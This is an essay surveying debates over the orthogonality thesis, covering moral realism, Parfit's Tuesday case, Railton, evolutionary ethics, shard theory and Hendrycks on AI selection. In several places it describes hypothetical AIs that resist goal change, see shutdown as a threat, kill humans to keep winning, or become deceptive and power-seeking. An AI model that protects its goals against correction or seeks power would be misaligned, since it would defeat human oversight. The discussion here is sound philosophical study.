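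The weakest claim is still useful. *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* notes that Yudkowsky once argued for rushing to build a superintelligence because he thought it would discover the meaning of life and then achieve it. That plan looks reckless if a superintelligence could just as well want paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a similarly limited conclusion, that if most possible goals would give an agent reason to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing a new agent that it won't seek power.

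Experiments can partly answer whether strange goals are any harder to build. Systems called behavioural foundation models first learn, without any reward, how actions affect an environment. When later given a reward function, they can act on it almost optimally without more training. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes one method in which the model predicts how much of various features each action will eventually bring, and a goal is a list of weights on those features. In the workshop, the features would be cubes and litres of water. Weights of 1 and 0 would make the planner pursue cubes, and swapping the weights would make it pursue water.

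These models do not serve every goal equally well. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that a model approximates each new reward by combining features it has already learned, losing whatever those features leave out. If the workshop planner had learned to track only cubes and litres, it could not represent the goal of keeping the noise down. In an extreme case, the approximated reward is zero everywhere, and every action looks equally good. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a more modest method that learns to improve a fixed way of behaving by one step. Across ten benchmark domains, this method raised performance on new rewards by 24% on average. It seems that training a model to find the best behaviour under every possible reward can be too ambitious.

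Many systems are much less flexible. The forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by a writer called Beren that cleanly separating goals from intelligence is possible but inefficient. A system trained on a single reward can learn directly what to do in each situation. It then doesn't have to search for a plan each time or learn anything that doesn't affect its reward, but it may perform very badly if the reward changes.

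A commenter on the post objects that the thesis is that for every goal there is some possible agent that pursues it, not that every agent could take on any goal. This is a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't help people who imagine a simple AI with a silly goal growing into a superintelligence with the same goal, because they assume that a particular system could become more intelligent and keep its goal.

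The strong form divides specialists too. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposes testing it by asking whether a paperclip maximiser could think at least 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. He was 99% confident that it could. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought this far too confident, and called even 50% efficiency only "very likely". If the strong form fails because some goals are unworkable, that could be bad for people, since Christiano thinks human values are more likely to be among those goals than paperclips are. One reason is that developers may be able to train a system reliably only on goals about its own sense data.

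### The frame problem

Heylighen objects that real intelligence cannot work without built-in values, because there are more possibilities than any computer could examine, a difficulty he calls the frame problem. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms.

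In his account, living things avoid this problem because their values direct their attention. Fear makes an animal notice a cracking twig and ignore the rest of the forest. Language models avoid it by choosing plausible continuations, and they learn what is plausible from human text full of human values. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a sensible next step. A machine that judged every step only by the number of paperclips would lack this filter and have too many possibilities to consider.

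Chess does not support his conclusion very well. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without examining every sequence. They estimate how promising each position is and concentrate on the best lines, and those estimates concern winning, not food or friendship. Heylighen accepts that such shortcuts exist but says that they are tied to particular problems. An agent in the open world needs a much broader sense of what matters. But what matters depends on the goal, and a burglar and a security guard, whose goals are opposed, will both notice the alarm, the open window and the dog.

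Arbital gives a similar answer to the worry that a machine without curiosity would neglect science. If people can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually help make paperclips, a machine at least as clever can see it too, and can study the subject for that reason without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

Heylighen also argues that no machine could list everything that might interfere with its paperclip production, from termites to meteorites, and then work out how to deal with each. This would be a problem for any goal. A doctor cannot list every possible threat to a patient either, but can still treat the likely ones. The orthogonality thesis requires only skill in pursuing a goal, not perfect maximisation. Heylighen argues more convincingly that a mind with many competing values adapts better than one with a single obsession, but those values would not have to be human.

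The objection is stronger as an account of how language models came to be. They learned facts and values from the same texts, so their sense of what is relevant may well reflect human values. That would support the dependence claim without ruling out strange minds made in other ways. Heylighen also understates how varied human text is. He says it is highly unlikely to include plans for murder, but crime novels are full of them, and a model that can write a convincing villain must have learned something about how villains choose.

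### The obliqueness view

Jessica Taylor rejects the strong form of orthogonality in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. In her view, becoming more intelligent tends to change what an agent values, but intelligent agents can still end up with different values. She calls this relationship oblique because it lies between intelligence having no effect on goals and intelligence settling them completely.

Taylor reads the strong form as a claim about the length of computer programs:

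length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

Some combinations of goal and intelligence are simpler than others, and Taylor expects the simpler ones to be more common. Suppose a planner takes 1,000 lines of code and a goal takes 100, of which 60 define a cube. If the planner already has the concept of a cube, the goal can reuse it, and the whole agent needs only about 1,040 lines. With a 100-line goal that used none of the planner's concepts, the agent would need 1,100.

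She also argues that learning can undermine the terms in which a goal is stated. A child who wants to make Father Christmas happy has to work out what that wish amounts to after learning that Father Christmas does not exist. Geraschenko's example is a machine that wants to maximize phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Once the machine understood chemistry, it would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up. Taylor suggests that even paperclips are a natural thing to want only at around human-level intelligence, and that they fit awkwardly into a more fundamental description of the world.

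She also argues that a difference in beliefs can be offset by a difference in values, leaving a person's choices the same. For example, one person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to them if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry. On average, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it 2.5, so they take it. A second person thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. Their averages are 2.67 and 1.67, each two-thirds of the first person's. The same ratio would hold for any other options, so the two people would always make the same choice.

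An observer who saw only their choices could not tell which person had which beliefs. Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so Taylor thinks it probably affects values too. She considers this argument weaker than one based on how real agents with limited computing power reason. The argument from observation also concerns what an observer can infer, not how a machine works. The workshop planner has a separate utility function whether or not an observer could identify it.

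Arbital's main argument that an agent's goals would stay the same is that the agent would protect them. Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered, would refuse a pill that made him want to murder, because he can foresee that he would kill people after taking it. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would not rewrite itself to care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips. This is a good answer to the idea that a clever machine would decide to want something better. It works less well against Taylor's examples, where the agent finds that its goal no longer has a clear meaning, without having chosen a new one.

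*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that it would lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. The maximiser would have to keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of the world, which its rivals would not need to do. The essay also accepts that one machine with a silly goal might win control before competition could eliminate it. One reader objected that ants thrive without much intelligence, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

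Neither essay gives reason to expect that intelligent machines would be kind. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off", or almost completely linked, though she admits that it is unclear what question this answers. The researcher Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and people could accept only some of them. Taylor disagreed because she thinks present human values could not survive the change intact and people have less influence over the outcome than Dai supposes.

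## Whether reasoning could lead a machine to morality

Even if a highly intelligent mind could in principle want anything, careful thought might change what it wants. People sometimes give up a goal because they come to see that it is wrong, and a superintelligence might do the same. The mathematician Olle Häggström worked out what would have to be true for this to happen, and Dung (2024) examines the argument in detail in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The argument has three premises.

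1. Moral realism: there are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks about them.
2. Moral knowledge: people can know these truths, so a sufficiently intelligent mind would find them.
3. Motivational internalism: anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.

If all three are true, it seems a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally, whatever its origins, and the orthogonality thesis would be false.

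Many philosophers take the premises seriously. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

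Suppose a man says that eating meat is wrong, then orders a steak without reluctance. An internalist would doubt that he meant it, while an externalist would say that he may believe it and not care. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh them. This view does not support the argument, since a machine might not be psychologically normal, or might want paperclips more than it wanted to be good. Dung therefore grants the strong version of internalism and argues that the conclusion still does not follow.

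### Hume, Kant and the coherent Caligula

An older dispute about what reason can do underlies internalism. Hume denied that reason can motivate anyone by itself. According to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

*Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden, 2018) describes how the dispute continues today. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues that anyone who deliberates about what to do is already committed to Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the rule that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. On her view, a machine that could deliberate would have this commitment too. Sharon Street, who sides with Hume, replies that deliberation by itself commits a person to almost nothing, and that what people have reason to do depends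 on the values they happen to start with.

Street, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, holds that something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny by the agent's other judgements about reasons. A person can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. But on this view no moral truths hold for every possible mind, so Street rejects moral realism in the form that the argument needs. The philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula, which Petersen (2016) discusses in *Superintelligence as superethical*, illustrates her position. This emperor wants as much suffering in the world as possible, and nothing else he believes or values conflicts with that. Korsgaard has to find a flaw in his reasoning, and it is hard to say what the flaw would be.

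Walden thinks that both sides overlook the norms people absorb from their society. A man who joins the queue at a museum does not usually weigh the benefits of queueing. He has absorbed a norm, and walking past the line never occurs to him. Walden compares such norms to the grammar of a language, which could have been different but is much harder to change than a wish for a cup of tea. If these norms help to settle what people have reason to do, as he argues, then reasons depend partly on the society that formed a person. That would support the dependence claim rather than the claim that intelligence alone could lead to morality.

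### Pain on Tuesdays

A non-moral example shows more clearly what it would mean for a goal to be mistaken. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who does not care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. Parfit stipulates that the man has no false beliefs, so he knows that the pain will hurt, that it will happen to him and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit calls him irrational because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to a milder pain on another day. Hume's followers disagree, because they think reason can criticise a desire only when the desire involves a factual error.

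If Parfit is right, a superintelligence might discover that its goal is a mistake. But his standard allows some strange goals, such as wanting parsley on the moon, which he calls an excellent whim. He calls it irrational to care greatly about everyone within a mile of home and very little about people a quarter of a mile further off, because the line is arbitrary. Yet he says that a person with no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. He leaves open whether reason requires anyone to care about morality.

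Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper by asking what his life would be like. One version of him, whom she calls Hortense, books an operation for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. But like Parfit's man, Hortense is indifferent only to future Tuesdays, so when the day arrives she is horrified and cancels. To carry out her plan, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital and outwit her Tuesday self, who remembers every detail of the arrangement. Much of what seems irrational about Hortense comes from this conflict with herself.

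Another version, Indy, has no such conflict. Because of an odd evolutionary history, on Tuesdays he is as calm about pain as a Buddhist monk. He feels the pain but does not mind it before, during or after. Street calls people like him ideally coherent eccentrics. Their values are bizarre but consistent, and she thinks they make no mistake.

Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy does not care about Tuesdays at all. He avoids distress, like everyone else, and if someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday from how calm he felt. Chappell proposes a test in which Indy must choose whether a machine will give him moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. The machine will make him feel the Tuesday suffering in full, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If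 he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

Chappell is right that Indy seems reasonable only because he does not suffer. But when Chappell calls the choice of Tuesday irrational, he relies on the intuition that Street disputes. She could answer that someone who consistently made that choice would be very strange but not mistaken. A machine that wants to count sand is more like this person than like Hortense, because its goal stays the same all week. Parfit could still tell the machine that counting sand is not worth doing, but even if the machine agreed, it would stop only if it cared whether its goal was worth pursuing.

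### Knowing without caring

Dung's main reply is that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. Internalism seems to contradict this, but he argues that it only concerns what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how studying ethics will affect anyone. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it. They say only that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses "wrong" to mean no more than "what other people call wrong". They could say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting".

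This reply succeeds against the three premises because it shows that they use "moral knowledge" in two senses. If knowing a moral truth means being able to state it and apply it correctly, a superintelligence would surely have moral knowledge, but internalism would not guarantee that it had any motive to act on it. If knowing a moral truth means sincerely judging it to be true, and such a judgement includes the motive, then intelligence alone does not guarantee that the machine will have moral knowledge. A machine without sincere moral judgements could still outplan everyone, even if we refused to call it superintelligent because it lacked this knowledge.

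The reply does not refute Korsgaard, because she claims that deliberation itself commits a person to morality, which is more than a claim about the meaning of "moral judgement". But she would still have to show that a machine good enough at planning to be dangerous must deliberate in her sense.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI also depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but each in a different sense. They think a machine that escaped our control would need general intelligence, which is like ours but greater and includes the ability to reflect on goals. They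 think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

Game-playing programs show why instrumental intelligence may not be enough to make a machine dangerous. They play far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they have no model of the world beyond the board. To become a threat, a chess program would have to recognise that people can switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could take such a broad view would never consider whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

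They imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. As they understand the risk argument, this machine could think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But it could not think that fair play is more honourable than bribery, that world domination would cause suffering, or that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the others.

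The risk argument does not depend on that line, however. The machine could think all of these things. It would have to know what makes people suffer to predict how they would respond to its plans, and it could easily learn that people admire fair play. But it might have no motive to act on this knowledge. It could even be able to reconsider its goal and see no point in changing it, much as Gandhi would refuse the pill. In his own summary of his paper, Dung gives the example of a player who wants his football team to win, and who might join the other side if his goal changed.

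Müller and Cannon foresee this answer. They ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation can still have other motivations, such as the sand-counter's strong motivation to count sand.

The best evidence that reasoning could lead a machine to morality is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Dung gives two reasons why machines might differ. The first is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. This seems too narrow, because people also value their faith or their country for its own sake, and some change their minds about these after an argument. The second is that training may fix a machine's goals separately from its reasoning. Whether that happens depends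 on how the particular machine is made, so we can't settle it through philosophy.

The football example also works best for a mind with one clear goal. As Müller and Cannon point out, people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A machine with several conflicting goals would have to do this too, and might end up with different priorities. But it could settle the conflict in many ways, and needing to settle it does not favour the moral one.

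Moral insight would not necessarily make a machine safe. Müller and Cannon say that some arguments support human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might reach this conclusion. They also accept that a powerful AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

### Working out a complicated goal

Petersen tries to show that reflection could lead a machine to morality, without assuming objective moral truths. He starts from the practical difficulty that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program in advance. It leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and all the people who might use it, into paperclips. The machine would have to work out these details, which means it would have to learn its own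 final goal.

It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. We learn instrumental goals by checking whether they serve some further goal. If a machine checks its paperclip goal against a further standard, that standard was its final goal all along. If it has no standard, any change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that the standard can be coherence, which is too formal to count as a goal. A coherent mind adjusts its beliefs and wishes until they fit together, and is willing to revise any of them. For example, a goal that both required and prohibited paperclips under 20 nanometres would have to change.

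From there he argues as follows.

1. A coherent planner cooperates with its future selves. Hortense does not, so she seems less like one person than like two.
2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant with the same goals.
3. The same is true looking backwards. The machine's designers are its predecessors, so it would ask what they wanted paperclips for and would make useful ones.
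4. The designers are successors of other people in turn. Even the machine of a mad scientist would look beyond her to the goals of humanity as a whole.
5. To look for a coherent way of acting on everyone's goals is, more or less, to reason ethically.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from a machine's successors back to its predecessors. A machine has a reason to pass its goals on to its successors, because otherwise nobody may achieve them, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop can know exactly what they wanted and still become a dentist. Petersen could reply that she already has goals of her own, whereas the machine is still finding out what its goals are and has little else to go on. That is plausible, but only if its makers have built it to treat their intentions as evidence about its goals. In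 that case, much of the credit for its good behaviour would belong to its makers rather than to its intelligence.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. He admits that a machine with a simple goal, such as copying one precisely specified paperclip, might have nothing to learn about its goal, in which case his argument would not apply to it.

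### Learning from other people

According to Dung, refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) comes closest to doing so. He suggests a "root connection" between learning how the world works and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, engineers could not remove a machine's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its general intelligence.

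Much of Railton's evidence comes from young children. A baby has to rely on its eyes and memory before it has evidence that they are reliable, because it needs them to collect that evidence. Similarly, it has to trust other people before it can learn whom to trust. Toddlers spontaneously help a stranger finish a task, and share what they gain from working with a new partner. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. A two-year-old is about as good as a young chimpanzee at solving problems alone, but children also join in shared tasks and divide the rewards. Railton thinks this is how humans came to have language and culture.

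Railton also argues that moral judgement uses our general ability to understand people. In his ethics lectures, he polled students on cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Between 60% and 70% said one should not beckon a man onto the track so that his body would stop the trolley. But 70% to 90% approved of waving the five workers off the track, even though the wave would lure another man to his death. Most students would trust a roommate less if the roommate had beckoned the man, but not if the roommate had waved to the workers. Railton suggests the students were considering what kind of person would do such a thing, though he says these informal polls can only be suggestive.

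People who lack moral sensitivity also provide evidence. Psychopaths tend to have poor attention and impulse control, and they are bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves. Manipulative people can be very successful, but according to Railton they succeed by exploiting a trusting community that others maintain. Dung reports Scott Aaronson's related observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This evidence is weaker, because many of the scientists who fled had lost their posts for being Jewish and did not need unusual insight to oppose Hitler.

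All this concerns human beings, in whom the same brain and the same childhood produce both kinds of ability. A machine could acquire them separately. A baby has to trust people to learn much, but a language model can learn how people behave from text that cooperative people have already written. In this respect it is like the manipulator, who benefits from a community without having to share its values.

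Dung treats Railton as if he had confused moral reasoning with moral motivation. That is not quite fair, because Railton's idea of ethical sensitivity includes giving weight to other people's goals for their own sake. But Railton does not show that a machine would need to give them that weight to become intelligent. It might learn just as well by predicting people accurately and cooperating when that was useful. Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", but this reason is instrumental and would disappear once people had nothing left to offer.

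Dung himself leaves open whether developers can train a machine to handle many complex real-world tasks by rewarding almost anything. If only some rewards work, high ability would limit which goals a machine could have. Railton proposes that developers give machines curiosity and a readiness to trust, and let them learn alongside people. He describes a way to make a moral machine, and does not claim that every intelligent machine would become one.

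### Doubts about our own values

If reasoning can change a machine's values, its designers have to ask whether the values they want to give it would survive scrutiny. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss one reason to doubt that they would. If you discovered that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia, your belief could still be true, but you would no longer have grounds for it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are like this belief, because natural selection shaped them and favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.

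Some of these arguments are global and target all of morality. In 2006, Street used one against moral realism, arguing that if moral truths existed independently of our attitudes, evolution would be extremely unlikely to have led us to them. This threatens the premise that an intelligent mind would find the moral truth, at least if it learns about morality from us. Other arguments are local and target only particular moral views. For example, some philosophers argue that evolution discredits egoism but not impartial kindness, or that it discredits our habit of putting humans before other animals.

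A successful global argument would leave designers unable to justify giving an AI any values. Telling it to follow whichever moral theory is true would not solve the problem, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement. A local argument would undermine fewer values but might change whose interests the AI should consider. If our preference for our own kind is only a product of ancient conditions, it may be wrong to ignore the preferences of animals or digital minds.

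Dale and Saad also ask what would happen if an AI came across these arguments itself. Developers could try to hide them, but the necessary facts are scattered throughout the training data. An AI that noticed the arguments were missing might conclude that they were good enough to be worth hiding. It might also first meet them while in use, and its values might change then. Developers could instead train it to accept only the good arguments, but an AI that learned to reject tribal prejudice this way might also stop valuing friends and family. It might even apply the same reasoning to its makers, who are imperfectly rational and chose its values for reasons of their own.

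They conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little in response to such arguments. A wrong response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, and even a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe. People should also be able to correct the AI's mistakes.

As one way to achieve this, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their illustration, the members are three copies of GPT-4, one judging actions by their results, another by duties and the third by common-sense morality. Researchers show them invented evidence that our belief in the badness of early death is an evolutionary accident. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. A single vote against would block the action.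 The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes, and it is doubtful that copies of one model, trained on the same text, would do so.

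## How evolution shaped human morality, and whether AI has a comparable history

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin believed these people would still have a conscience. In his view, any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once it was about as intelligent as a human, but what it thought right would depend on how it lived.

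His claim covers only social animals, so we cannot use it to predict what an intelligent thing with no social instincts would be like. It does raise the question of which parts of human morality come from peculiarities of our species and which would appear in almost any creature that lives among others. Biologists have since partly answered this question by working out several conditions under which natural selection favours helping.

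### Relatives

An animal that gives up offspring to help another passes on fewer of its own genes, so natural selection might seem to leave no room for sacrifice. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how it can. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, and a gene that makes its carrier help them can spread if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a given gene. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

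Suppose a squirrel's alarm call draws a hawk's attention, so that the squirrel has one fewer offspring on average, while the relative that hears it has three more. Selection favours calling if the relative is a sibling, because r × b is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring lost. For a cousin, r × b is only 0.375, and the cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring before selection favoured calling. The rule also makes sense of Darwin's bees. After the mating season a drone does no work, so keeping him alive brings almost no benefit to outweigh the honey he eats, even though he is a brother.

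Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, and it doesn't require animals to calculate how closely they are related. People rely on rough cues to recognize kin, such as having grown up in the same household, and these cues can lead them to love an adopted child who shares no recent ancestor with them. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Evolution might have given them precise instincts about who shares 50% of their ancestry and who shares 12.5%, and they might never feel kinship with anyone else.

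### Partners who will meet again

Unrelated animals can also gain by helping each other, but each has a reason to take the help and give none. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to help with the other's harvest. If both help, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each neighbour does better by refusing, whether the other helps (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). Two self-interested neighbours therefore both refuse and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

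The calculation changes if the neighbours may meet again. Let w be the probability, after each harvest, that there will be another. One neighbour plays tit-for-tat, which means helping the first time and then copying the other's last move. The other could always help, always refuse, or alternate between refusing and helping, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The expected totals are as follows.

| Chance of another round (w) | Always help: 3/(1 − w) | Always refuse: 5 + w/(1 − w) | Alternate: 5/(1 − w²) |
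|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 9/10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Against tit-for-tat, constant refusal does no better than steady help once w, the chance of another round, reaches 1/2, but alternating between refusing and helping does better until w reaches 2/3. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved that if neither of these strategies does better than steady help against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. With these payoffs, then, no strategy does better if w is at least 2/3, which means the neighbours can expect three rounds or more.

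Around 1980 Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to two tournaments of the repeated game with the same payoffs. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won both. None of the programs had ancestors or feelings, so this kind of cooperation does not require a human evolutionary history.

However, constant refusal is stable too, because a lone tit-for-tat player among people who always refuse gets 0 in the first round and never makes up the loss. Cooperation also depends on each side being able to hurt the other. If one neighbour is so strong that it still gets 4 points a round from open hostility, more than the 3 it would get from mutual help, no number of future meetings gives it a reason to cooperate.

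### Empathy as a by-product

People care about others even when they expect no favour in return. They wince when a stranger drops a rock on his own toe, even if they will never see him again. *Human Values Are Contingent* offers a guess at the reason. Our ancestors had to predict one another to tell friends from those about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but each ape had a brain much like the others'. It could use its own brain as a template by taking on another ape's preferences and knowledge and seeing what thoughts followed. The imagined feelings were never completely separate from the ape's own, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that natural selection later reused the same mechanism to let apes think about themselves.

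An AI in training cannot take this shortcut because it does not start with anything like a human brain. It has no toes or pain signals, so it cannot learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn about people as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this difference to the one between human and robot arms. Someone who had studied only human arms might expect every arm to need blood, but a robot arm runs on electricity instead.

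Proponents of this account of how sympathy evolved admit that it is oversimplified, and the page presenting it reports no experiments to support it. Even if the account is right about apes, it explains only how sympathy began in one lineage and does not rule out other routes. A language model learns to represent people in great detail before it has a settled character, and later training builds that character partly from the same material. Its picture of itself could therefore overlap with its picture of people, though it would develop the two in the opposite order from us. Such an overlap would not necessarily make it care about anyone.

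### What other minds might share

Reciprocity is the part of human morality that depends least on human history. Any two agents that expect to meet again, can recognise each other and can harm each other have a reason to keep the peace, whether they are apes, companies or programs. But a machine could cooperate without the feelings that people have about it, only as a means to its other goals, and stop when it learned that the next encounter would be the last. Most people do not treat their friends like this, because they feel gratitude, loyalty and guilt. Yudkowsky and Soares think we have such feelings because our ancestors were not yet clever enough to reason explicitly about the benefits of friendship. A mind that could do so from the start might never need them.

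Concern for those who cannot return a favour is harder to explain. Evolution can explain care for helpless young, because a baby is close kin and gains an enormous amount from being fed. Reputation may extend this care to strangers, since people who see someone being kind are more likely to trust that person later. But kinship and reputation do not fully explain anonymous gifts to people on another continent, or worry about the suffering of chickens. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that our feelings for friends, lovers and family blurred together into a general goodwill, and that this happened only because of how sophisticated our brains were when we needed those feelings. Aliens with family trees like those of ants, whose workers are close kin, would have had less use for such goodwill.

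Cultural accidents also shaped human morality. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the belief that God made all human beings played a large part in ending most slavery. They suggest that it may have spread partly because it obliged Christians to send out missionaries. They would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us.

That figure is a guess, and they may exaggerate how fragile universal concern is. Before Christianity existed, the Mohists of ancient China taught impartial care for everyone, and Buddhists taught compassion for all living beings. Humans seem to arrive at the idea fairly often once they start to argue about right and wrong, but these examples cannot show how often minds without human feelings would.

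### Values learned in a lifetime

In the explanations so far, natural selection built human concerns more or less directly. Another view is that it built only some fairly simple rewards, from which each person learns their values after birth. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner defend a version of this view in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). Genes can specify a response to sugar on the tongue, but they cannot easily specify love for a particular grandmother, because the brain forms its concept of her only after birth and stores it differently in each person.

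Pope and Turner describe a baby who drinks some juice by chance. The sweetness triggers an innate reward, which strengthens the brain activity that led to the drink, such as the activity that made the baby reach for a juice pouch in front of it. After many repetitions, the baby has what they call a shard, a learned influence on its decisions that becomes active when juice is around and pushes it towards drinking. Once the child can plan, the shard can also affect its plans, for instance by leading it to go to the kitchen. An adult has many shards, including some that concern friends or honesty, and the adult's choices come from competition and compromise among these shards.

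The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), similarly divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. He puts more weight on the drives, arguing that human kindness depends on particular social instincts that nobody has yet explained in detail. He thinks an AI that learned as the brain does but lacked those instincts could be as callous as a psychopath.

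If these writers are right, a machine's lack of hominid ancestors matters less than the original argument implies. It lacks our innate rewards and a human childhood, but engineers could in principle provide substitutes for both. Pope and Turner find this encouraging, because billions of people have come to care about others through learning, and researchers can study how they did it. But some children from loving homes grow up callous, and twin studies have found a strong genetic influence on callousness, which suggests that good lessons are not enough if the innate rewards are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that simply raising an AI like a child would work. They argue that human culture affected us as it did because of the details of our brains, and that another species would have reacted differently to the same events.

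### Hendrycks on competition among AIs

An AI could also have an evolutionary history of its own. The biologist Richard Lewontin defined natural selection as needing only three conditions, none of which requires genes or bodies. Individuals must differ, some of the differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants must resemble their parents.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. There are many different systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. He expects competing companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI and to adopt whichever agents work best. He thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

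He doubts that the mechanisms behind human kindness would protect us. Machines are not our relatives, and if they far surpassed us in every ability, they would have little to gain from our help or to fear from our retaliation. Between exact copies of one program, however, relatedness is 1, and Hamilton's rule favours any sacrifice that benefits the other copy more than it harms the one making it. If several lineages of programs competed and reproduced freely, each might come to resemble a hive whose members are devoted to their own line but not to outsiders. A comparable history might therefore give machines something like a morality without any concern for people.

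### Breeding and running wild

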